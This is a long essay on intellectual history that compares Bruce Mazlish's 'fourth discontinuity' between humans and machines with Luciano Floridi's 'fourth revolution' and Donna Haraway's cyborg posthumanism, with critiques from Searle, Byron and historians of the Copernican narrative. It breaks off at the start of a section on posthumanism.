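# Bruce Mazlish's fourth discontinuity compared with Floridi's fourth revolution and posthumanism

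## Mazlish's argument and the sequence of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

In 1967 the American historian Bruce Mazlish used the term "fourth discontinuity" for the supposed break between humans and the machines they make. Mazlish (1923–2016) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for almost half a century, wrote on psychoanalysis as well as technology, and published a book on the idea in 1993. By "discontinuity" he meant a difference in kind rather than in degree. He argued that science had already removed the discontinuities between the Earth and the heavens, between humans and animals, and between the conscious and the unconscious mind, and he expected the fourth to be removed too.

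Other writers have since disputed the boundary between humans and machines. The philosopher Luciano Floridi placed a "fourth revolution" after the same three episodes of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Donna Haraway and the posthumanists attacked the idea of a separate and self-contained human for different reasons, and transhumanists propose to cross the boundary deliberately. Mazlish made his argument before them, but he did not invent the sequence it rests on.

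### Freud's wounds and Bruner's continuities

The sequence comes from Sigmund Freud, who was trying to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. Freud (1917) wrote in *Eine Schwierigkeit der Psychoanalyse* that the obstacle was emotional rather than intellectual. In his theory, all love is at first directed at oneself, and some of it stays that way for life. He called this narcissism and thought that humanity as a whole shared it. He argued that scientific research had so far dealt this collective self-love three *Kränkungen* (insults or mortifications).

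*One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1920), the English version, calls the blows cosmological, biological and psychological. In Freud's account, people before Copernicus took the Earth's central position as a sign of its dominance, which suited their wish to be lords of the world. Before Darwin, they denied reason to animals and claimed divine descent for themselves. Freud thought this gulf was a late invention, since small children and peoples with animal totems did not see one. Psychoanalysis delivered the most painful blow by teaching that nobody can wholly tame the sexual drives and that mental processes are in themselves unconscious, so the ego is "not master in its own house".

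Freud acknowledged that these ideas were not new. Aristarchus of Samos had put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, and Schopenhauer had described an unconscious will. Freud ends the essay by answering his critics, writing that it is no wonder the ego refuses to believe in psychoanalysis.

He gave the same list in his Introductory Lectures of 1915–1917, in a passage that Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* reprints. This version of the Copernican blow adds that the Earth, besides being off-centre, is a tiny speck in a system of hardly conceivable size. In the same article, the historian of science Gabriel Finkelstein argues that Freud took the pairing of Copernicus and Darwin from Emil du Bois-Reymond, a Berlin physiologist whose popular essays Freud had read. In a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882, du Bois-Reymond called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic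 world". His tone was very different from Freud's, since he said that thanks to Darwin, man had taken "his proper place at the head of his brethren". Freud added the idea that these discoveries wounded humanity, and he put his own work at the end of the series.

Forty years later, the American psychologist Jerome Bruner retold the story as a series of lawful continuities, which removed much of the injury. His essay *Freud and the Image of Man* (1956) appeared in Partisan Review for the centenary of Freud's birth. Bruner credited the earliest continuity not to Copernicus but to Greek thinkers of the sixth century BC, who had proposed that air, iron, water and bone are all forms of one underlying stuff and obey common laws. The sciences of man made no such early progress, and the breaks between man and animal, sanity and madness, child and adult, and waking reason and dreams each survived as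 a "cherished discontinuity". In Bruner's account, Darwin then set all living creatures "on a common footing", and Freud proposed a single set of explanations for man at his best and at his worst.

Bruner kept some of Freud's psychology. He thought that people defend a flattering picture of themselves with great skill, and he added that resistance is also political, because governments rest on an uneasy agreement about human nature and so have reason to guard it. But Freud was describing blows to people's self-love, while Bruner was describing which laws cover which things, and a continuity of that kind can hold whether or not anybody feels hurt. Mazlish took his vocabulary from Bruner and his account of resistance from Freud.

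### The article of 1967 and the book of 1993

Neither list includes machines, and developments in computing and cybernetics at the time explain why Mazlish thought of adding them. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), had described a person's intentional movement and a torpedo homing on its target in the same terms. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that he could conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

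Mazlish opened his article with a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a computer shows two scientists the message "I think, therefore I am", according to *After-Class Writing*, a page of student summaries from a college course on the text. The joke refers to Descartes, who treated animals as machines and reserved thought for humans.

Mazlish argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each removed a break that people had believed in, and that one major break remains: "it is the discontinuity between man and machine" (quoted in Hong). Explaining the Future's *Fourth Discontinuity* sets out his two reasons for expecting this break to disappear. The first is that nobody can realistically think of humans without machines any longer. Mazlish held that our ancestors became human through "a continuous interaction of tool, physical, and mental-emotional changes" (quoted in *After-Class Writing*), which makes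 tools part of the species' origin rather than a later addition. The second is that the same concepts now explain how people and many artificial mechanisms work. He concluded that people and machines lie on one spectrum with no absolute divide, not that they are identical.

Mazlish thought people hold on to the idea of a break between humans and machines out of pride, which shows itself as distrust of technology. He read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* as records of that distrust. Giving up the idea, he thought, would let people live on reasonable terms with an industrial world, while clinging to it would lead them either to fear their machines or to trust them blindly to solve every human problem. These consequences are a reason to want his conclusion accepted, but they don't show that it is true.

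The 1993 book, *The Fourth Discontinuity: The Co-Evolution of Humans and Machines*, includes a great deal of history alongside this argument. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book lists the golem of Jewish legend, the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson showed in eighteenth-century Paris, intellectuals' responses to the Industrial Revolution, Pavlov's research on the mechanical side of behaviour, and Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a design for mechanising calculation. Mazlish also discusses Butler at length. In Butler's *Erewhon*, a writer describes how far machines have advanced in a thousand years, asks what they might become in twenty million, and wonders whether it would be safer to stop them now. Butler was applying Darwin's theory to machinery thirteen years after *On the Origin of Species*, which gave Mazlish a precedent for the term "co-evolution". Mazlish used it to mean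 that humans and their machines have shaped each other throughout history.

The book also describes a future in which "combots", Mazlish's word for computerised robots, live in symbiosis with people and might become a new species. Humans would meanwhile grow more mechanical in body and mind and become "something like a new species", *Homo comboticus*, which would replace what he called precomputer man. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993) described the scenario as "heady" and the study as provocative. Kirkus Reviews judged the book interesting in places but sometimes obvious, "flat and meandering", and in the end unconvincing.

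### Three meanings of continuity

The Kirkus reviewer accepted that people and machines have demonstrably shaped each other, but said the idea that they share one essential nature seemed "destined to remain a metaphor". Mazlish did use one word for several claims that need different evidence.

Mazlish sometimes used "continuity" to mean that the same concepts explain humans and machines. The science of his day partly supported this, since feedback describes both a steadying hand and a guided torpedo. But explanations this general apply to almost everything. If common laws are enough for continuity, then Bruner's Greeks had already joined humans to machines, along with rocks and rivers, and the computer was not needed to establish it. A shared vocabulary can also mislead. Biologists of the 1960s borrowed "program", "code" and "message" from computing, and Hong reports that historians dispute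 how useful the borrowing was. Evelyn Fox Keller judged the borrowing from information theory almost useless to molecular biology, because genetic information is not the quantity that engineers measure, though she accepted that the new metaphors mattered. The evidence therefore supports a real overlap in how scientists explain people and machines, but a smaller one than the shared words suggest.

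Mazlish had the best evidence for his claim that humans and machines co-evolved. Stone tools are older than our species, and it is hard to deny that engines and factories have changed the people who worked them over the last three centuries. But this mutual influence is little evidence that humans and machines are alike. Fig trees and fig wasps, for example, have shaped each other for millions of years and are still very different organisms.

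The remaining claim, that humans and machines differ only in degree, is the one that would abolish a discontinuity, but Mazlish's history supports it least. A computer of 1967 was far ahead of any person in speed of arithmetic and far behind in conversation, so its place on the spectrum depended on the trait one chose to measure. Darwin had a better answer to this problem than Mazlish did. Humans and apes descend from common ancestors, so a chain of intermediate creatures once connected them, each barely different from its parents. No such chain of descent connects a person to a computer. The automata do not fill the gap either, because a similar performance need not come from the same process. Vaucanson's duck appeared to eat and digest, but the grain went into one compartment and prepared droppings came out of another.

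### Precedent, pride and manufacture

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from the sequence, because a reader who has seen three supposed breaks fail half expects the next to fail too. This is weak induction, partly because there are only three cases but mainly because Mazlish picked cases in which a supposed break had failed, and a list made that way will always show breaks failing. Claims of continuity have also gone too far. Once Copernicus had made the Earth a planet, it seemed natural to suppose that the other planets were like it and had inhabitants, but nobody has found any. Nor do the precedents support one another as evidence. Biologists accept common descent because of fossils, anatomy and genes, and would do so even if Copernicus had been wrong. Freud's case is also disputed. Psychologists broadly accept that much mental processing is unconscious, but many reject the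 theory of drives and repression that he built on it. The precedents do justify being less confident that a boundary is real just because it feels obvious.

A shorter argument for Mazlish's conclusion does not need induction. If animals are machines, as Descartes held, and humans are animals, as Darwin showed, then humans are machines. The argument is valid, but it depends on Descartes's premise, which few people who accept Darwin would grant in the sense Descartes intended.

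The appeal to pride has a different defect. If Mazlish was right that people believe in the break because it flatters them, their belief is poor evidence for the break, since they would hold it whether or not the break existed. But flattering beliefs are sometimes true, so their belief is not evidence against the break either. Freud's version of the appeal is worse because his theory predicts that the ego will reject psychoanalysis, so a critic's objection seems to confirm the theory and cannot count against it.

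It is also unclear whether pride makes people resist continuity with machines or accept it. Hong notes that Wiener, in *God and Golem*, drew the implication that humans become equivalent to God by making a machine that learns. An engineer who hopes to build a mind may find continuity with machines far more flattering than discontinuity.

The largest difference from the earlier cases is that people make machines. The Earth was moving before Copernicus, and humans were related to apes before Darwin. If machines come to differ from humans only in degree, engineers will have brought that about, so the claim could have been false in 1967 and become true later. *Homo comboticus* is a clear example, because the gap closes partly through changes to the humans. People could also decline to produce this continuity, as Butler's Erewhonians did when they destroyed their machines.

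Mazlish could partly reply that making a thing can be a way of finding something out. When the chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828, he showed that a substance familiar from living bodies could be produced without one. A working machine can similarly show that some ability does not require a human brain, which would have been true before anyone built the machine. However, this reply applies to only one ability at a time. It does not establish a general conclusion about humans and machines, or a date by which the break must occur.

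### The centre of the cosmos as a place of no honour

Historians have criticised the first step of the sequence. Freud assumed that the centre of the universe was a place of honour and that losing it was humiliating. Dennis Danielson, a literary scholar at the University of British Columbia, calls this assumption a cliché. Danielson (2001) argued in *The Great Copernican Cliché* that equating an Earth-centred cosmos with a human-centred one is unfair to medieval cosmology and hides the fact that many Copernicans felt exalted when the Earth joined "the dance of the stars".

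In Aristotle's physics, the Earth sat at the centre because heavy matter falls there, not because the centre was a place of dignity. Up was better than down, and the centre was the lowest point. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, collects examples from Danielson's work, including a medieval writer who placed the Earth in "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Dante put hell at the Earth's core. The French philosopher Rémi Brague had already reversed Freud's version in the title of *Le géocentrisme comme humiliation de l'homme* ("Geocentrism as the humiliation of man"; Brague, 1990). *Topography in the Timaeus*, a study of Plato and Augustine, traces the idea of the Earth's surface as the lowest place back to Plato.

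The story of the dethroned Earth does not describe what most educated Europeans believed in 1543, because they did not see the centre as a privileged place. There is at least one clear earlier exception, the tenth-century Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon, who reasoned that nature puts what matters most in the middle, like the kernel of a fruit, and concluded from the Earth's position that man was the purpose of creation. Singham suggests that the story first developed around 1650, after astronomers had accepted the Sun-centred system and the centre had come to look privileged. The early resistance to Copernicus came largely from astronomers and physicists, who had good reasons for it. They could not explain why things would fall on a moving Earth, or what kept it in motion.

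If the historians are right, and the evidence favours them, their objection weakens some parts of Mazlish's argument more than others. His claim about continuity still holds. Aristotle's followers had taught that the Earth and the heavens were made of different matter and obeyed different laws. Copernicus helped to remove this difference in kind by making the Earth a planet, and so part of the heavens. The change disturbed people. Singham quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the questions it raised for Christians, such as how men on other planets could descend from Adam or know of the Saviour, and where God's throne could stand in an infinite universe. The objection affects Bruner's version even less, because he began with the Greeks and did not need Copernicus.

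The psychological half of the argument is weaker. Mazlish wanted a pattern in which science removes a break and people resist out of wounded vanity, but Copernicus, his first case, no longer fits it. Darwin remains a good example, and so does the hostility to Freud, if one trusts Freud's own diagnosis of it. Freud's remark in the Introductory Lectures that the Earth is a tiny speck does not rescue the Copernican case. Smallness can humble people whatever they think of the centre, but Ptolemy had already treated the Earth as a mere point beside the sphere of the stars, so that idea was not new in 1543 either.

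### How easily the list grows

Because the rules for membership in the sequence are loose, other writers have added to it. Gerhard Vollmer, a German philosopher of science, extended Freud's list of wounds to seven, drawing on evolutionary theory and brain research. Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, extended Mazlish's list in *The Fifth and Sixth Discontinuity*, on his site The Technium. Kelly accepts the removal of the first four discontinuities and proposes that science will next dissolve the one between matter and information, because some physicists suspect that atoms are fundamentally made of bits. He then expects the breaks between subject and object and between past and future to disappear, and later perhaps those between the conscious and the unconscious world and between the real and the imaginary.

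The difference between an atom and a bit does not fit Mazlish's pattern. His discontinuities all set humans, or the human mind or home, apart from something else, while a person could give up the difference between atoms and bits without any loss of standing. Kelly's sixth case does not fit a series of demotions either. He relies on the physicist John Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment, in which a measurement made late seems to settle how a particle behaved earlier, and on Wheeler's speculation that observers take part in shaping the laws of physics. The experiment does not require that reading, but if that reading were correct, minds would help make the universe, which is a higher position than medieval astronomers gave them.

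## Floridi's fourth revolution and where it departs from Mazlish

Luciano Floridi's addition to the list stays closer to Freud's original than Kelly's does, because it concerns the standing of humans. Floridi is an Italian philosopher who taught at Oxford and now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. His "fourth revolution" is a change that computing has made in how people understand themselves. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, uses the similar phrase "fourth industrial revolution" for a stage in the history of production that follows steam power, electricity and the digital computer. The machines behind Floridi's fourth revolution therefore belong to Schwab's third.

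### The argument and its development

In *Turing's three philosophical lessons and the philosophy of information* (2012), Floridi says that science can change how people understand the world and how they understand themselves. He calls these its extrovert and introvert effects. The revolutions of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had both effects, and he argues that computer science has had both since the 1950s. It has given people new powers over natural and artificial things, and it has changed their idea of who they are. They are slowly accepting that they are informational organisms, or inforgs, rather than "standalone and unique entities". Inforgs depend on their connections with one another and live in the infosphere, an environment of information that they share with natural and artificial agents. Floridi's representative figure for this revolution is Alan Turing, the British mathematician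 who described a general-purpose computing machine in 1936.

Floridi recognises some of the weaknesses in the sequence he extends. He calls Freud's grouping of the three revolutions "rather self-serving" and doubts, as Karl Popper did, that psychoanalysis is a science in the way astronomy is. He therefore offers neuroscience as a substitute for Freud, since he needs only the conclusion that minds are not transparent to themselves. He is less careful with Copernicus. In *The Fourth Revolution in our Self-Understanding* (Floridi, 2014), he describes the centre of the universe as "a most comfortable and reassuring position", the assumption that Danielson and other historians reject.

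A larger difference between the earlier revolutions and the fourth is that the earlier ones rest on discoveries that can be stated without mentioning anyone's self-image. Copernicus found that the Earth moves, and Darwin found that species have common ancestors. It is harder to name a discovery in computing that shows humans to be informational organisms. People may think of themselves differently because they spend their days with computers, much as some people in the age of clockwork thought of animals as clocks. Such a change can happen whether or not the new picture is accurate.

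For the idea, Floridi cites his 2008 Metaphilosophy article, *Artificial Intelligence's New Frontier*. It is about artificial companions such as Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, and Primo Puel, an interactive doll that had sold more than a million copies. He wrote that these products did their social job well, "even if they have the intelligence of a toaster". He expected later companions to record their owners' whole lives and eventually to imitate those owners after death. He concluded only that humans "might be" informational organisms (inforgs), "not so dramatically different from clever, engineered artefacts". A year later, in *The Information Society and Its Philosophy*, he allowed that the difference was significant, but still not dramatic. In a talk summarised by the Oxford Internet Institute (2011), he contrasted inforgs with "disconnected agents".

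By the time of *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi was emphasising the position humans have lost more than what they resemble. In a letter defending the book, he wrote that after Turing, humans are no longer at the centre of the world of information. On his publisher's blog, he named two challenges to human exceptionalism: artefacts that behave smartly can outperform people in the infosphere, and the choices that people regard as free turn out to be easy to predict and manipulate.

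### What the word "inforg" adds

Suppose a woman drives home with a navigation app. Her phone sends her position and speed to a server, which combines them with reports from thousands of other phones, estimates the traffic and suggests a side street. When she takes it, she changes the traffic that the server measures next. She is ordinarily described as using a computer, and as the same driver she would be without it, only with a better route. That description leaves out the loop in which she receives, produces and alters information. A driverless car could take her place in this loop, because the server needs the same data and the same response from either.

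Calling her an inforg describes her as the same sort of participant as the car. It also covers facts that "she uses a computer" leaves out, for example that strangers' routes depend on her data and that a company may hold a record of her movements.

*A look into the future impact of ICT on our lives* (2007) defines the infosphere as the whole informational environment, with all the entities in it and their interactions. Floridi includes offline and analogue information, so the word does not mark a sharp line between the woman with the phone and a driver of 1960 with a paper map. The change is in "ontological friction", his term for the forces that oppose the flow of information. He imagines a scale from 0 to 1, on which a firewall that let nothing through would score 1. The driver of 1960 could see a traffic jam but had no easy way to tell thousands of other drivers about it, while the woman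 with the phone tells them without trying.

Floridi's method also limits what the example can prove. He holds that a question makes sense only at a stated "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features to consider. He compares this to the currency of a price, since a buyer told that a second-hand car costs 5000 also needs to know whether that means pounds or euros. The woman and the driverless car are alike at a level that includes only positions, speeds and responses, but not at one that includes being tired or afraid of a crash. Mazlish had the same difficulty with the concepts that humans and machines share, but Floridi's method makes it explicit.

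Floridi is less clear about whether people have always been inforgs. In the 2007 article he gives the rule of thumb that "If you spend more time connected than sleeping, you are an inforg." By that test, a shepherd without a phone is not an inforg. But in the same article he writes that digital technologies have "brought to light the intrinsically informational nature of human agents", which would mean the shepherd was an inforg all along. Only the second version describes a discovery like Darwin's, because on the first, engineers and telephone companies have made people into inforgs and nobody was mistaken about human nature before.

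### The two theses compared

Floridi credits the sequence of three revolutions to Freud and refers readers to a 2009 book by Friedel Weinert. Mazlish is not in the reference lists of Floridi's 2007, 2008 and 2009 articles, or in the bibliography of the 2014 book as reprinted in its Arabic edition, *الثورة الرابعة* (Floridi, 2017).

Mazlish's fourth boundary is a difference in kind between humans and machines, while Floridi's, in the later statements of his thesis, is a privileged position that humans thought they held. A being can lose such a position to something quite unlike itself. A chess champion who loses to a computer is no longer the best player, but the defeat does not show that the two work alike. Floridi's thesis could therefore be true and Mazlish's false, although Floridi's 2008 wording about clever artefacts comes close to Mazlish's view.

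They also disagree about what removes the boundary. Mazlish saw the computer as a late episode in a co-evolution that began with stone tools. Floridi denies that digital technologies are mere tools like the wheel or the engine, and he dates the change from the 1950s. In the 2014 book he divides human development into three stages by how societies use information: prehistory, before there were records; history, when societies keep records but depend more on other technologies; and "hyperhistory", when societies cannot do without machines that process data.

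Floridi thinks that machines succeed largely because people rebuild the world around them. Engineers automated dishwashing by building a closed box of hot water that suits a machine of very limited ability, rather than a robot that washes dishes at the sink as a person does. Floridi expects people to adapt whole environments to machines in the same way. His account covers a case that troubled Mazlish's argument, in which a machine takes over human work without resembling the human who did it.

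In Floridi's account, people do not have to merge with their machines. In the abstract of his 2007 article, he predicts that "we shall become not cyborgs but rather inforgs". He thought most people would avoid becoming cyborgs if they could, and he mocked the idea of implanting a wireless headset in one's ear, calling being on call all day "a form of slavery". People become inforgs, he wrote, through changes in their environment and their idea of themselves, not through "some fanciful transformation in our body". He also imagined microchip tags inside humans and animals in the same article, so he was not ruling out implants, but he did not think they were what makes people inforgs. In the preface to his 2014 book, he calls posthumanism and the singularity (the idea of runaway machine intelligence) suggestive but unconvincing. Mazlish's forecast of *Homo comboticus* did involve changed bodies,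 but his two arguments for continuity do not depend on that forecast.

Mazlish holds that humans differ from machines only in degree, whereas Floridi reserves the grasp of meaning for humans. Ivanković (2015), in *Filozofija informacijske revolucije*, a Croatian survey of Floridi's thought, explains that Floridi considers humans the only semantic inforgs and computers syntactic, because computers handle symbols by their form without grasping what they mean.

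Ivanković illustrates the contrast with a puzzle from psychology. Four cards show E, T, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over E and 7. Only about 5 per cent of educated people get this right, while a computer works it out at once. Most people solve the same puzzle easily when the rule is that anyone who borrows a car must fill the tank. This is good evidence that people reason better when a problem means something to them, but it does not show that only people could grasp meaning. Floridi later treated the matter as unsettled. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes a list of philosophical issues in which Floridi includes "our uniqueness and originality as producers of meaning and sense".

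### Searle's objection

The American philosopher John Searle reviewed the 2014 book harshly in The New York Review of Books, which then printed a letter from Floridi with Searle's reply. Searle is known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and seems, to people outside the room, to understand the language.

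Searle distinguishes two senses of "information". A person who knows that it is cold has that information consciously, whatever anyone else thinks. A temperature gauge contains information only because conscious people can read it. In both senses, information depends on consciousness, which depends on the brain, which depends on chemistry and physics. If Searle is right, information cannot be the basic stuff of reality. He took Floridi to believe that it is, because Floridi had written that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real".

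Floridi replied that, like Kant, he did not know whether the world in itself is informational. He claimed to know only that people now conceive of it that way, for instance when they treat DNA as code or the mind as software. He also rejected Searle's division between what depends on an observer and what does not, because many things are relational. Whether a substance is food depends on both the organism and the substance, though sand is never food. A train timetable also depends on the right kind of message and receiver.

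Searle thought that this left Floridi with a claim that was either false or trivial. He wrote that the world is not informational, and that conceptions of the world are trivially so because they all convey information. But a description can convey information about something without describing it *as* information, as when an anatomist describes the heart as a pump. Floridi's claim that describing things as information now prevails is a claim about intellectual history, which could be true or false.

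The passage Searle quoted allows this reading, because Floridi had made the equation conditional on interpreting reality informationally. The appeal to Kant was also consistent with Floridi's earlier position. Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, notes that Floridi had already rejected the theory that reality is ultimately digital. However, Floridi's 2007 phrase about the "intrinsically informational nature" of humans is about what people are, and Searle read him fairly on that point.

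The comparison with food is closer to the real disagreement. Food needs an eater, but not a conscious one, since bacteria eat. If information needs only a receiver that responds to it in the right way, a thermostat might qualify and Searle's premise would fail. Searle is right if the receiver has to understand the information, and a timetable does seem to need a reader who understands it. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) sided with Searle, writing in a letter to the same magazine that an enormous amount of talk about information and computation confuses the two senses.

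Searle made another criticism that is more damaging to the idea of a fourth revolution. He argued that the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious exist whether or not anyone observes them, but that Floridi's information does not. Floridi's reply weakens his case further, because if he claims only that people have changed how they conceive of the world and themselves, he has described a change of outlook rather than a discovery like Copernicus's or Darwin's. The criticism applies less to Mazlish, because thermostats regulate temperature and early humans used tools, whatever anyone thinks about them.

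Searle also said he found nothing in Turing even remotely like Floridi's views. Floridi had conceded part of this in 2012, when he wrote that Turing never focused on the concept of information and that the index of *The Essential Turing* has no entry for the word. He can still defend choosing Turing as the figurehead, because Turing's work could have changed how people see themselves without his intending it. As Floridi points out, Copernicus probably did not mean to start a revolution in self-understanding.

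### Byron's objection

Floridi ended the 2008 article by hoping that the transition would be "as ethically smooth as possible". Michael Byron, also a philosopher, agreed in *Floridi's fourth revolution and the demise of ethics* (2010) that there was reason to worry. He argued that the prospect of digitally enhancing people opens the door to engineering human nature, and that the revolution Floridi envisaged would end traditional ethical theory.

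This is a serious problem for theories that derive how to live from a fixed human nature, as Aristotle's does. If engineers can choose human nature, they can no longer use it to judge which choice is good. Other traditional theories are less affected. A utilitarian can still ask whether an alteration would make lives go better, and Kant meant the moral law to bind every rational being, human or not. It is also doubtful that enhancement is part of Floridi's revolution. In 2007 he set genetic modification aside as too distant to discuss, and he denied that becoming an inforg requires a new body. Byron's warning applies more directly to *Homo comboticus*.

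Floridi departs from traditional ethics by seeking an ethics that does not privilege the natural over the synthetic and by counting some artefacts as moral agents. In Ivanković's account, Floridi separates accountability from responsibility. A robot or a company, like a child, can be accountable for a harm while somebody else, or nobody, is to blame. This would add agents to moral theory, but it leaves the older questions about human intention and blame unchanged.

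### Agency without intelligence

Floridi can call such things agents because his definition is broad. Ivanković lists three conditions, none of which mentions understanding: an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and adapts. When IBM's computer Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Floridi (2011) concluded in *Children of the fourth revolution* only that artefacts "can be smart without being intelligent".

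He extended this view to language models in a 2023 editorial, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. He thought the models restructure their training text in new ways rather than merely repeating it, but he found them brittle. One, for example, failed to identify the only daughter of Laura's mother. After moving to Yale, he restated the position for a lecture titled *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. The abstract, from the Moritz College of Law, describes AI as "a radically new kind of agency" and says that AI systems act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi holds that AI has disproved the long-held assumption that acting intelligently requires intelligence.

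Floridi's view places people and machines together in the class of agents, which would have suited Mazlish. But it also restores a discontinuity in exactly Mazlish's sense, because Floridi holds that machines understand nothing, which makes them different from people in kind and not just in degree. He can consistently say that humans have lost their central position to things that understand nothing. It is harder to reconcile his view with his 2008 statement that humans are not so dramatically different from clever artefacts, unless understanding is a minor part of being human.

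Other writers would not attribute agency to language models themselves. *Transforming Agency* (2024) treats the models as automata rather than agents and warns of dangers in the formula "agency without intelligence". Carrigan places the agency in the wider system, not in ChatGPT on its own.

Floridi's evidence for the break is also out of date. Current models easily answer the question about Laura's mother, and Floridi expected most such errors to disappear as models kept learning. If such errors supported his view, correct answers should count against it. If no performance could count against it, he needs a theory of what understanding is, as Searle has in his theory of consciousness.

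Floridi's claim in his 2014 letter that digital systems cannot think or know is hard to reconcile with his own method. He praised Turing for refusing to ask whether a machine can think until the level of abstraction was fixed, but the letter doesn't name a level. Some machines now understand a good deal at a level that includes only answers and solved problems. They may understand nothing at a level that includes conscious experience, but Floridi would have to explain why that level is the right one.

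## Haraway's cyborg, posthumanism and transhumanism

More than twenty years before Floridi predicted that people would become inforgs rather than cyborgs, Donna Haraway wrote that they were already cyborgs. Haraway, who trained as a biologist and taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published her essay in the journal Socialist Review in 1985. The essay, *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016 reprint), defines a cyborg as part organism and part machine, existing both in fiction and in "social reality". She meant actual couplings of bodies and devices in medicine and war, but she also used the cyborg to represent people whose identities have no pure or natural origin.

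### Three boundaries and a political purpose

Haraway argued that three boundaries had broken down in American scientific culture by the late twentieth century. She thought the boundary between humans and animals had broken down because nothing in language, tool use, social behaviour or mental life convincingly separates them. She saw the animal rights movement as a clear-sighted response to this.

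Haraway called the boundary between organisms and machines "leaky". Older machines did not move, design or govern themselves, so people could be confident they were only caricatures of living things. Newer machines had blurred the difference between what develops by itself and what is designed from outside. She wrote, "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert."

Haraway considered the remaining boundary, between the physical and the non-physical, part of the one between organisms and machines. Microelectronic devices are everywhere and nearly invisible, and she described the best of them as "nothing but signals". She thought this made them more dangerous, citing the cruise missile as an example. It also made them easy to move, which she connected with "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore", since people are much less mobile than machines.

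Two of these breakdowns correspond to Mazlish's discontinuities between humans and animals and between humans and machines. Haraway does not arrange them in a series of great discoveries, so her argument does not depend on precedent as his does. But she mostly asserts the breakdowns without proving them. Her claim about machines amounts to the sentence "Now we are not so sure", and people can be unsure where a line falls even when there is one. The breakdown between physical and non-physical is the least convincing as a claim about kinds of thing, because a radio signal is as physical as a hammer. Her claim that small, invisible machines are hard to see politically is more convincing.

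The essay had a political purpose. In an interview with Markussen, Olesen and Lykke (2000), *Cyborgs, Coyotes and Dogs*, Haraway recalled that Socialist Review had asked socialist feminists to write about their future early in the Reagan presidency, when the American left was in retreat. She thought many on the left saw technology only as domination and appealed to an imagined organic body to resist it. She also denied that women share a natural essence that could unite them. The cyborg has no Garden of Eden to return to, so it suited a politics of chosen alliances. Her example was the Livermore Action Group, a campaign against a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, which brought together witches, engineers, Christians, mothers and Leninists.

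Haraway described the essay as an argument for "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries and for responsibility in their construction". She did not think the confusion was good in itself. A cyborg world might mean a final "grid of control" over the planet, or it might mean that people stop fearing their kinship with animals and machines. She wanted readers to keep both possibilities in view.

Haraway wrote about the women who assembled chips in Asian factories, while Mazlish wrote about the pride of humanity in general. His two reasons for continuity would be the same whoever owned the machines, and a reader could accept everything he says about people and tools without learning who gains from a particular machine. Haraway's essay adds that question, but it does little to strengthen his case, because the political use of an idea is not evidence that it is true.

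Readers disagreed about the essay from the start. Haraway told Markussen and colleagues that the journal's East Coast editors opposed publishing it and that some readers took it for a euphoric celebration of technology. She described it as "neither technophobic, nor technophilic". She had written parts of it in "a contained ironic fury" and learned that irony is risky when readers do not share the writer's background.

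### The fourth wound

Haraway returned to the subject in *When Species Meet* (Haraway, 2008), a book mostly about dogs. She goes through Freud's three wounds and adds a fourth, "the informatic or cyborgian", which "infolds organic and technological flesh". She presents the addition as her own. She names the French philosopher Jacques Derrida as her guide to Freud and takes the term "Great Divides", for the supposed breaks between nature and society and between human and nonhuman, from Bruno Latour. She does not mention Mazlish, who had added machines to the same list 41 years earlier.

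The two additions are different claims. Joining flesh and technology does not make them alike, any more than co-evolution does, so it would not establish Mazlish's conclusion. It is enough for Haraway because she is arguing against human exceptionalism, by which she means the premise that humans alone are not made up of dependencies on other species, and dependence does not require likeness. In *After Species Meet*, Csicsery-Ronay (2010) identifies her model case as *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives with four sorts of bacteria and so has five genomes. The bacteria remain bacteria, but the organism is not a self-contained individual. Haraway's fourth wound is therefore a weaker claim than the end of Mazlish's fourth discontinuity, and easier to establish.

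Haraway's version of the Copernican wound also differs a little from Freud's. She says that Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre, but she emphasizes what came later, a universe of times and spaces without purpose. This avoids part of the historians' objection that the centre was never a place of honour. It does not describe Copernicus's own view very well, since he believed that God had built the world for human beings.

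Haraway reports in a note that the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who had read the manuscript, objected that Freud used the list of wounds as propaganda for his theory of the unconscious and unfairly dismissed older crafts of healing the soul as mere suggestion. Stengers also pointed out that human exceptionalism has not been the only Western tradition. Haraway accepts that she has sometimes let Descartes stand for the whole of the West. This concession also matters for Mazlish, because abolishing a discontinuity is a smaller change if only some people believed in it.

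### Posthumanism and the missing body

Writers often call Haraway a posthumanist, but in the same book she says she never wanted to be one, "any more than I wanted to be postfeminist". She thought too much remained to be done for people who have to live with the categories "woman" and "human".

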